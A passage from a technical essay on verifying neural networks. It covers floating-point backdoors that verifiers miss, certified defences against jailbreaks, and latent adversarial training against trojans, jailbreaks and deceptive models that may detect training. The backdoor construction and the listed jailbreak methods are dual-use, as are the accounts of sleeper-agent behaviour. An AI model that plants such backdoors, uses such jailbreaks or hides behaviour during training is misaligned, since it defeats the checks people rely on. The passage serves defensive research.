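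Two other benchmarks put a generator in front of the network. In one, the generator distorts a handwritten digit by an amount that depends on a few latent numbers, and a classifier must still recognize the digit for all permitted values. This describes realistic distortions better than separate limits on each pixel. However, the latent numbers are inputs to the combined network, and none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe permits changes to a network's internal activations or weights.

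They also do not describe a vision-language benchmark. One benchmark in the extended track has "multimodal" in its name but no published description. Two tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its instances, so no tool has proved any of them.

The hardest instances come from certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. At a perturbation size of 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network had 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, the latter about one point higher than AD-CERT's. A wider version had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but only 60.28% certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be between 60.28% and 74.61%. At 8/255 the verifier timed out on fewer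 than 1.4% of the images, so a better verifier would hardly raise certified accuracy, as with AD-CERT. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and the winner solved 38.

### How reliable the answers are

The organizers usually don't know the right answer to an instance in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. If this confirms the violation, every tool that claimed a proof loses points. A tool therefore isn't penalized for a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

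On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The scoring treated all 200 as correct, which lowered every other tool's score on the benchmark. ACT's proofs may be correct, but an ordinary attack could find almost no counterexamples in these instances, so the benchmark can't expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

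Some results that count as proofs come from unsound methods. SobolBox samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found stay within the permitted range. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox reported nine proofs and gave two wrong answers. NNV and another tool, n2v, can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

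Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them solvable, so the correct answers are known. Four tools got all of them right, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one. The other benchmark grew out of Zhou and colleagues' work. In 2026 it had 60 instances, only some of which were built to contain a hidden counterexample. Five tools each reported proofs for 14 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. The winner gave only one wrong answer in the whole regular track, and it was on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

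A more thorough safeguard would require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The competition's organizers call this a longer-term goal. Most results in the competition come without such a proof, so they are not certificates in the strict sense, and users have to trust the verifier's code.

### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Verifiers reason about a mathematical function with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the next whole number. The order of additions then matters:

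$$(16777216 + 1) - 16777216 = 0, \qquad (16777216 - 16777216) + 1 = 1$$

Many verifiers widen their bounds slightly to allow for rounding. This makes them sound for the exact function, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that it doesn't make them sound for the deployed program, which may add the same numbers in a different order or with a different precision. On a graphics card, the order can vary from run to run.

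The paper describes how to turn the sum above into a backdoor. A neuron with constant inputs and the weights 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An attacker can connect it to the rest of the network so that one value leaves the network's classifications unchanged and the other makes it misclassify. Szász and colleagues added this neuron to one of Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST networks. The altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

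Other backdoors are triggered by the order in which numbers are added. One network had an accuracy of 0.11% when a graphics card processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The hardest version to detect adds 512 ones, adds a huge number, and then subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the huge number comes first, rounding removes every 1 added to it and the result is 0. A verifier that computes bounds from left to right does not account for the result of 0.

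Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, and all eight missed both the precision backdoor and the backdoor with 512 ones. The precision backdoor activated, but the one with 512 ones never did in the eight computing environments the team tried, so the latter shows a gap in the guarantee more than a practical attack. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find cases where two verifiers were unsound.

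An ordinary network contains no such neurons, and rounding usually changes its output only slightly. A slight change can still matter near a decision boundary, and Szász and colleagues cite work that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering the operations. They offer no remedy, but they expect that a practically sound verifier would need detailed information about the deployment environment. If the environment always uses the same order and precision, ordinary interval arithmetic is sound as long as it follows them exactly. Otherwise the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

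The competition has run into the same problem. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another. If near misses were accepted, two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because a property can be true as written and false once its limits are loosened slightly. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organizers compute the output with fixed software. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one recent work on certification that accounts for rounding.

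### Language models

Deterministic proofs for text models have so far mainly covered small classifiers. The usual adversary replaces words with synonyms. A verifier encloses the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box or a zonotope and passes these sets through the network.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers against an adversary who could move the embeddings of one or two words by a small distance. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) reached 12 layers with a new kind of zonotope and proved for some sentences that no combination of synonym substitutions changes the label. Both results concern a single label, whereas a chatbot produces a long answer in which each word depends on those before it. Shah's objection about specifications applies in full to such answers.

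A guarantee can cover a much larger model if it doesn't depend on the model's internals. Kumar and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Attackers can often get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of odd-looking tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads). The defense is a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
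2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the filter flags a harmful request with nothing appended, the procedure also rejects that request after an attacker appends up to $d$ tokens, because one of the versions it checks is the original request. The proof takes one line and works for a filter of any size, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. The procedure requires up to $d+1$ runs of the filter. It also makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt may look harmful once its ending is missing.

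Frontier models are much larger than the networks that have been verified. Some developers keep their models' sizes secret, but Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly in 2024, has up to 405 billion parameters. That is about 2,900 times as many as VGG16 and over five million times as many as the ViT networks, the only transformers in the table above. Larger perturbations and longer inputs would make verification even harder.

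### Statistical certificates

Randomized smoothing gives robustness guarantees for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier adds separate Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the network gives the top answer on a share $p > 1/2$ of all noisy copies. If an adversary moves the image by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old one heavily. Even for the worst possible network, the share of copies with the top answer can't fall below

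$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, for example, no change of total (Euclidean) size below about 1.16 can alter the answer.

The formula is exact, but nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate a lower limit on $p$. This limit is wrong at most once in 1,000 times, and so is the certificate based on it. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of full-size images against changes of total size up to 0.5. Gowal's interval-trained network certified a far smaller share of downscaled images, but the two results measure the size of a change differently.

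Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't need a relaxation of the network's activations. Its guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and certifying each answer takes many thousands of runs. Ye and colleagues (2020) adapted smoothing to text in *SAFER*, using random synonyms instead of Gaussian noise, and applied it to BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters.

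The statistical method in NNV and n2v, conformal inference, gives a weaker guarantee than smoothing. A smoothing certificate covers every change within the radius, and is probabilistic only because it is computed from random samples. Conformal inference bounds how often the outputs for randomly drawn inputs fall outside a predicted range. An adversary doesn't draw inputs at random, so a property can pass this test and still have a counterexample.

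### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want proofs to carry much more weight than any of these results could. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. The authors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, whose team discovered adversarial examples. Their framework has three parts:

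- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue, with their coauthors, that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. The two had already answered the objection that proofs about large networks are out of reach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which suggested that powerful AI could write both a program and the proof that it is safe. People would only need to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it, and they wouldn't have to understand the AI that wrote it.

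In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proofs about software are useful but argues that they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. A proof works from formal rules, and biology has no complete set of them. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, for example, would require predicting what arbitrary molecules do in a human body. Even with perfect rules, the verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for a system as complicated as a body or a city. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous, because better proof search wouldn't solve problems of modeling and measurement.

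Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson and other critics in January 2025 that the proposal doesn't depend on a perfect model of the world. She argued that a model can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that a guarantee for a limited use, such as controlling a piece of infrastructure, can be valuable even if it doesn't cover everything an AI might do. This is a good answer to the demand for completeness. It leaves open whether anyone can build a model that is cautious enough for the threats that worry both sides most, such as engineered pathogens or the manipulation of people, but doesn't rule out nearly every useful action.

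The competition's lsnc benchmark is a small example of the problem. It is about keeping a simulated quadrotor stable, and the two leading tools solved all 80 of its instances. This was possible because the benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs hold for that approximation, so someone still has to measure how closely a real quadrotor follows it.

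## Attacking and training on activations directly

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, but anyone who has a model's weights can search for a change to its activations that makes it misbehave. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes this search part of training. An adversary changes a hidden layer's activations, within a fixed limit, to make the network fail. The developers then adjust the weights so that the network behaves well despite the change.

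Latent adversarial training (LAT) is convenient for text because attacks like PGD take small steps, which are possible between activation values but not between words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes LAT as more general than adversarial training on inputs. It also repeats a warning from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that it is unclear how to check whether a model is robust to adversarial text, because finding such text is a hard discrete search problem.

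The latest work on LAT raises doubts about how far the earlier successes extend. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier versions trained models against attacks that were too similar. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answer, while the attacks used in training mostly produced one. Chen and colleagues tested their alternative on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are about the size of the models in the main experiments of 2024, so none of these experiments shows how well LAT works on models as large as today's leading ones.

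### One training step

The developers first pick a hidden layer. Let $f$ be the part of the network up to that layer and $g$ the part after it, so the output on an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. One step on a training example then goes as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $x$ and record the activations.
2. Add a change $\delta$ to the activations, run $g$ on the result, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
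3. Move $\delta$ a little in the direction that raises the loss. If it now exceeds the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, scale it back. Return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. Keep the final $\delta$ in place and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

Steps 2 and 3 are PGD, applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. For a whole training set, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, t_i\big)$$

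where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $t_i$ for the correct answer to $x_i$. The adversary tries to solve the inner maximization, but PGD may stop short of the true maximum.

This is the untargeted version, in which the adversary gains from any departure from the correct answer. A targeted adversary aims at one particular bad answer $\tilde t_i$ and looks for the change that makes it most likely:

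$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde t_i\big)$$

For example, when a prompt asks how to build a bomb, an untargeted adversary only has to stop the model from refusing, even if the answer is nonsense, while a targeted adversary has to make the model likely to give the instructions.

The small network with an adjustable output weight, $y = w(a - b)$, shows the effect of a training step. At $x = 0.5$, both activations are 0.5. If the adversary may move each by up to 0.3, it follows the gradient to $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, where $y = 0.6w$. Training then lowers $w$ to $2/3$, so that $y$ is at most 0.4. Convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT) works similarly, but its attacker searches a relaxation computed by a verifier, whereas in LAT the developers choose the size of the region.

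### Hidden layers of robust image classifiers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Nupur Kumari and colleagues report that adversarially trained image classifiers resist small changes to the image much better than small changes to their hidden activations. They used LAT to fix this weakness. They set each layer's budget in proportion to the average distance its activations moved when they attacked test images in the usual way.

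They then took adversarially trained classifiers and trained them for one to five more passes through the data. Each step combined an attack on the image with an attack on one hidden layer. For comparison, they continued ordinary adversarial training on some copies, and on others they replaced the hidden-layer attack with random noise. The table gives accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the image, and ordinary accuracy for two of the methods.

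| Dataset | More adversarial training, attacked | Random noise, attacked | LAT, attacked | More adversarial training, ordinary | LAT, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
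| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |

Random noise helped little or not at all, so the benefit came from choosing the change adversarially. On Restricted ImageNet, LAT lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved as Kumari and colleagues moved the attack to deeper layers, but fell over the last few.

Their explanation is based on how much each part of the network can magnify a change. If $f$ magnifies distances by a factor of at most $L_f$ and $g$ by at most $L_g$, the whole network magnifies them by at most $L_f L_g$. Making $g$ less sensitive lowers this limit. But a network can be insensitive to its input even if one of its parts is very sensitive. The small network is an extreme case, because its output is 0 for every $x$, yet changing $a$ and $b$ separately can change the output a lot.

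Kumari and colleagues also used hidden layers to find real adversarial images. Their attack finds a harmful change to the activations, then looks for a permitted image that produces activations close to the changed ones, and repeats both steps. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than PGD. The search for a permitted image matters for verification because it can turn an internal state that might be spurious into a concrete counterexample.

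### The Surgeon

Adam Jermyn proposed LAT for a different purpose in June 2022. Like Hubinger, he was concerned about deceptive models. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) thank Jermyn, Christiano and Hubinger for their posts on the idea.

Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon sees the Agent's internal state and can edit it, for instance by adding 5 to one neuron's value. In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon would look for the internal switch that the factors flip. Jermyn suspected that a model in the early stages of deception might have a similar switch, connected to a circuit that detects training. If the Surgeon flips this switch during training, the bad behavior produces a high loss, so gradient descent can train against it.

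The Surgeon has to be safe, so Jermyn wanted it to be much simpler than the Agent. He had in mind something like a fuzzer, a testing tool that feeds a program altered data until the program breaks. The Surgeon could follow the gradient, or try random edits and keep the ones that raise the loss.

A Surgeon without limits always wins. If the Agent must never write the word "kill", edits to the final layer can simply force that word. Jermyn therefore suggested limits on the edits:

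- Depth: the Surgeon may not touch the last few layers.
- Sparsity: it may change only a small share of the activations in a layer, for example 10%.
- Size: it may not make extreme changes, even to a single neuron.

He expected researchers to find suitable values by experimenting on small models. They could start with tight limits and loosen them as the Agent improves. If the Surgeon keeps winning no matter how long the Agent trains, the limits are too loose and the requirement is not satisfiable.

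One reader suggested replacing the separate limits with a single limit on the total change, which would allow the Surgeon to make a few large edits or many small ones. The main language-model experiments use a limit of this kind, on the Euclidean length of the change. A limit of 1, for example, allows a change of 1 to one neuron or of 0.1 to each of 100 neurons. Some of these experiments also include attacks on layers close to the output, which Jermyn wanted to rule out.

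Jermyn's readers raised two problems with the search for the switch. First, it might be as hard as factoring, if the only edit that works encodes the factors themselves. Second, training against the Surgeon might favor models whose internal computations are scrambled, since the Surgeon couldn't find a useful edit in them. Someone replied that a model could scramble its computations only if it knew its own activations and could control them. That answers the worry about deliberate scrambling, but gradient descent might still favor scrambled weights without any planning by the model. Jermyn thought that LAT has to start before a model becomes deceptive, because a deceptive model might already have hidden the switch.

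### Failures that nobody has identified

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT protects against failures that the developers don't know about. In their scenario, nobody edits the activations of the finished model, and the latent attacks are only a training method.

They first planted trojans in each model. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden response to a particular trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on data without triggers, using adversarial training, LAT, or random changes to a hidden layer. Finally, they measured the model's ordinary performance, its response to the triggers, and either its robustness to new attacks or, for text generators, how well it had forgotten unwanted text.

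| Task | Model | Layer attacked | LAT compared with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | the last before pooling | 68% larger gain on new attacks and on patch trojans, 1.5% on trojans with natural triggers |
| Detecting injuries in text | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | 1.1% larger gain on new attacks, 1.0% on trojans |
| Writing text, Anthropic-HH data | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | about equal at forgetting unwanted text, better at removing trojans |
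| Writing text, BeaverTails data | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | better at forgetting unwanted text, worse at removing trojans |

The percentages compare gains in the area under a curve of robustness against ordinary performance. All the large gains were on images. The improvement was tiny on the injury task, which uses the data from Ziegler's project, including adversarial examples that people wrote by hand.

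The text comparisons are also less direct than the image comparison. Gradient steps don't work on words, so the baseline attacked the word embeddings, which are the network's first internal values. Both adversaries could therefore produce values that match no real text, and the experiment mainly compares an attack on the embeddings with an attack a few layers later.

The two Llama-2 experiments used the same trojans but gave opposite results for removing them. In some configurations, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues concluded that LAT is less predictable than adversarial training and takes more work to set up. It is sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to select the budget, so they tried many budgets and compared the best trade-offs.

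They also clipped each changed activation to the range between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of examples. This keeps the adversary away from irrelevant internal states. The clipping range resembles the ranges in interval analysis, but it covers only the examples in the batch, whereas a verifier's range holds for every permitted input.

### Failures of a known kind

The targeted version uses what developers know about a failure. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge. For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The adversary changes activations to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training then updates the weights to do the opposite.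 A second loss, computed without any attack, keeps the model useful on harmless requests.

In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary could change layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each, but only at the positions of the request and not at those of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limits by trying several values. They combined LAT with attacks on the word embeddings. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, they reported these results:

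| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker begins the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (search for odd strings) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (a stronger search of this kind) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
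| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first five rows give the share of attacks that succeeded. The combined method did better than refusal training against all five attacks but lost 2.6 points on MMLU. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't include a model trained with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the latent attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues did include such a model in their Llama-2 comparison, where adding the latent attacks gave the best robustness on average.

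LAT also took far less computation than searching for real adversarial text during training. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, needed more than 700 times as many passes through the Llama-2 network and about 36 times as many GPU hours.

Training against an untargeted adversary worked about as well as training against a targeted one, or slightly worse, for most of the attacks. It worked much worse against prefilling and GCG but did less damage to general performance. The success rates come from an automatic grader, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. A second grader gave higher rates but similar comparisons. People could still jailbreak the model by hand, for example by presenting a request for weapon instructions as a question about history for school.

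The backdoor experiments come closer to the RSA-2048 example, because the developers don't need to know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They compared ordinary preference training, which teaches the model to prefer harmless answers, with the same training under latent attacks. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

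| Trigger | Before | Preference training | With latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

These scores are for prompts that contain the trigger, which the models never saw in this training. The latent attacks made the answers much safer, although they may not have completely removed the backdoor in the second row. Relative to preference training alone, the MMLU score fell by at most one percentage point in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the tenth.

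Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could even strengthen this backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to this "Sleeper Agent" problem, but that goes beyond their evidence. Their five models had simple keyword triggers, and the adversary had examples of the general kind of harm to look for, which a developer can't provide without knowing what the hidden behavior looks like.

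The third application was unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. One method, RMU, reduced Zephyr-7B's score on questions about cyberattacks from 43.2% to 28.4%. Adding LAT reduced it to 24.4%, about what guessing would give, but lowered the MMLU score by another 1.2 points. Much of the knowledge was still easy to recover. After up to 20 rounds of training on the same two examples, models unlearned without LAT regained on average 74.7% of the performance they had lost, and models unlearned with LAT regained 59.9%.

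### Attacks that are too much alike

A targeted adversary pushes the model toward one prepared answer for each request. Chen and colleagues argue that this poorly represents real jailbreaks, which may get the model to play a role, discuss a hypothetical case, write code or answer in another language. The schoolwork question that worked on Sheshadri's model is consistent with their argument, although one example is weak evidence.

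Some later methods don't need a prepared answer. ReFAT shifts the model's activations along the difference between their averages for harmful and harmless requests, so that the later layers process a harmful request as they would a harmless one. Deep-Refusal makes a similar change at randomly chosen layers and positions. Chen and colleagues say that shifts like ReFAT's still tend to produce direct compliance rather than the variety of real jailbreaks.

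Their own method searches for several different changes at once:

1. Choose a set of directions, and add one of them to the activations in an early layer at every position of the text.
2. In a deeper layer, measure how much the activations move on average over a batch of harmful requests. Do this for each direction.
3. Adjust the directions so that these average movements are large and different from one another.
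4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction, and to answer harmless ones as the original model did.

Step 3 maximizes the nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is higher when its columns are long and point in different directions. For example, two average movements of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they are identical. Averaging over requests also favors directions with a consistent effect, because movements in opposite directions cancel.

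This objective rewards large changes without referring to harmful answers, because a large change to a model that would have refused is expected to make it stop refusing. Chen and colleagues report that the attacks remained effective and that the answers fell into more distinct groups of meaning than those from earlier attacks. They also report better robustness to jailbreaks without excessive refusals of harmless requests.

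Their criticism also applies when the budget is large enough. A region of activations may contain many kinds of failure, but training adjusts the weights only in response to the points the search returns. If the search keeps returning the same kind of failure, the model may never train on the others.

### A ball around the activations

Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) could support stronger assurances where the stakes are high. They are right that the adversary gains options, because it can choose internal states that no real input produces. But the relaxations that verifiers use contain every reachable activation by construction, while a ball of a chosen radius around a training example's activations may not contain them all.

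The original small network, with $y = a - b$, shows the difference. At $x = 0.5$ both activations are 0.5. If the adversary may move each one by up to $e$, its best choice is $a = 0.5 + e$ and $b = 0.5 - e$, which gives

$$y = (0.5 + e) - (0.5 - e) = 2e$$

The specification requires $y \le 0.4$, so the network passes for every $e$ up to 0.2. At $e = 0.2$ the ball is a square in which $a$ and $b$ each range from 0.3 to 0.7. The ball includes the pair (0.7, 0.3), which no input produces, but excludes (0, 0), which the network produces for every $x$ from −1 to 0. The triangle relaxation allows (0, 0), as any relaxation must, because the network can produce it. It excludes (0.7, 0.3), because $a = 0.7$ requires $x$ to be at least 0.4 and $b = 0.3$ requires $x$ to be at most 0.3.

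Several balls together can cover all the reachable pairs, which run from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With $e = 0.2$, the squares around the activations at $x = 0.2$, $x = 0.6$ and $x = 1$ do so, and $y$ is at most 0.4 in each of them. These three bounds therefore prove the property, much as a verifier can by splitting the input range. This works only because we know exactly which pairs are reachable. Developers of a language model lack this knowledge, so they can't tell whether the balls around their training examples cover the activations that other prompts will produce.

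A network can pass the test around one example and still fail on real inputs. Suppose the output is

$$y = a - b + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.3)$$

The new term is 0 unless $a + b$ exceeds 1.3. This network violates the specification for every $x$ above 0.67, and at $x = 1$ its output is 7. But in the ball of radius $e = 0.1$ around $a = b = 0.5$, $a + b$ is at most 1.2, so the new term stays at 0, $y$ is at most 0.2, and even an exact search finds no violation.

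With $e = 0.2$ the ball contains a failure. At (0.7, 0.7), which the network produces for $x = 0.7$, the output is 1. But a gradient search that starts at the center raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by equal amounts, because both changes increase $y$. So $a + b$ stays at 1 and the new term never switches on. The search ends at (0.7, 0.3), where $y = 0.4$ is still acceptable. Random starts find the failure only if they land where $a + b$ is above 1.3, which is 1/32 of the ball.

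A sound verifier can't certify this network for inputs from −1 to 1. Its relaxation has to contain the pair (1, 1), so its upper bound on $y$ is at least 7.

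## What a specification of internal freedom must state

A claim that a network withstands internal changes is not well defined unless it specifies which changes. Developers who use latent adversarial training choose a layer and a radius by experiment, while a verifier derives the region of permitted changes from the weights. Both are special cases of the requirement that the output meet a given condition for every permitted input and every permitted internal change.

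Let $f$ be the part of the network before the change and $g$ the part after it. The specification requires that

$$g(f(x) + \delta) \ \text{ is acceptable for all } x \in X \text{ and all } \delta \in \Delta(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\Delta(x)$ the set of changes the adversary may make while the network processes $x$. If the adversary may act at several layers, $\delta$ has one entry per layer, and the network adds each entry to that layer's activations before it computes the next layer.

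For the small network, with $a = b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = a - b$, one complete specification is:

- Permitted inputs: every $x$ from −1 to 1.
- Permitted changes: add to $a$ and $b$ any two numbers between −0.3 and 0.3.
- Output condition: $y$ is at most 0.4.

The activations are equal before the change, so $y = \delta_a - \delta_b$. This can reach 0.6, and the network fails.

Coverage now means that, for every real input $x'$ that matters, there is a permitted $x$ and a permitted $\delta$ with $f(x) + \delta = f(x')$. The network then gives the same output as it would on $x'$, so a proof of the specification also covers $x'$. Satisfiability still requires that some useful network can meet the specification.

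Coverage seems automatic if $X$ already contains every input that matters, because the adversary can choose $x'$ itself and leave the activations unchanged. This is the case for verifiers that work with a box of inputs. Developers of a language model usually have only a list of prompts, so internal changes have to stand in for all the prompts that aren't on the list.

### Which layers the adversary may change

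An adversary who can freely change the last layer's scores can force any output. If a classifier's top score leads the next one by $m$, an adversary who can move each score by slightly more than $m/2$ can change the label. No later layer can correct the change, so the only weights that help are those that make the lead larger.

Moving the adversary to an earlier layer gives the network a chance to ignore or correct the change, but it can reduce coverage. In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary who acts before the model checks for the factors would have to write them into the activations, whereas one who acts after the check only has to change the result from "absent" to "present". The permitted layers therefore have to include one after the check but before the model settles on an answer.

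Nobody knows in advance where a model might perform such a check. If it does so in the last few layers, a rule against editing those layers also stops the adversary from triggering the failure. This problem is partly avoidable in language models because they run through all their layers again for every token they write. An adversary that can edit activations only at the prompt's tokens can't set the answer directly, even if it may edit late layers there.

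### How far a change may go

The usual budget limits the size of $\delta$. But the size of an activation depends on how the network happens to scale its internal values. Multiply the small network's hidden values by 10 and its output weights by 0.1:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x) = 10a, \qquad b' = 10b, \qquad y = 0.1a' - 0.1b'$$

The network still computes the same function, but an adversary who may move each hidden value by 0.3 can now move $y$ by only $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, compared with 0.6 before. The network therefore passes the specification it previously failed. This shows that a norm budget does not limit the function's behavior. Training against a fixed budget can also lower the loss just by making the activations larger.

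Normalization layers inside the network don't fix this problem. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each block of layers, so the block receives the same values whether the activations were $v$ or $10v$. The activations can therefore be ten times larger without hurting the network's performance, which makes a change of fixed size ten times smaller relative to them.

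Normalizing the budget by each neuron's standard deviation helps. If $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of $a$ is about 0.32, and that of $a'$ is ten times as large. A budget of one standard deviation per neuron lets $y$ reach about 0.65 in both versions. Budgets for whole layers, like those Kumari's team used for image classifiers, have the same effect after the whole layer is rescaled, but not after single neurons within it are.

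Whitening goes further and takes correlations between neurons into account. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations on some reference data, the budget becomes

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} \delta \;\le\; r^2$$

This limit stays the same under any invertible linear recoding of the layer, including the multiplication by 10. But in the small network, $a - b$ never varies, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The natural convention is to forbid changes in directions along which the activations never vary. The adversary then can't change $a - b$, and the network passes for every $r$.

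That is the right answer for this network, but whitening derives it from the data rather than the weights. Suppose the network has a second input $t$ that is 0 throughout the reference data, and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$. The reference activations are unchanged, so the whitened adversary still can't separate $a$ from $b$. But at $x = 1$, $t = 1$, the network produces $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $y = 1$, a real violation that the specification leaves out.

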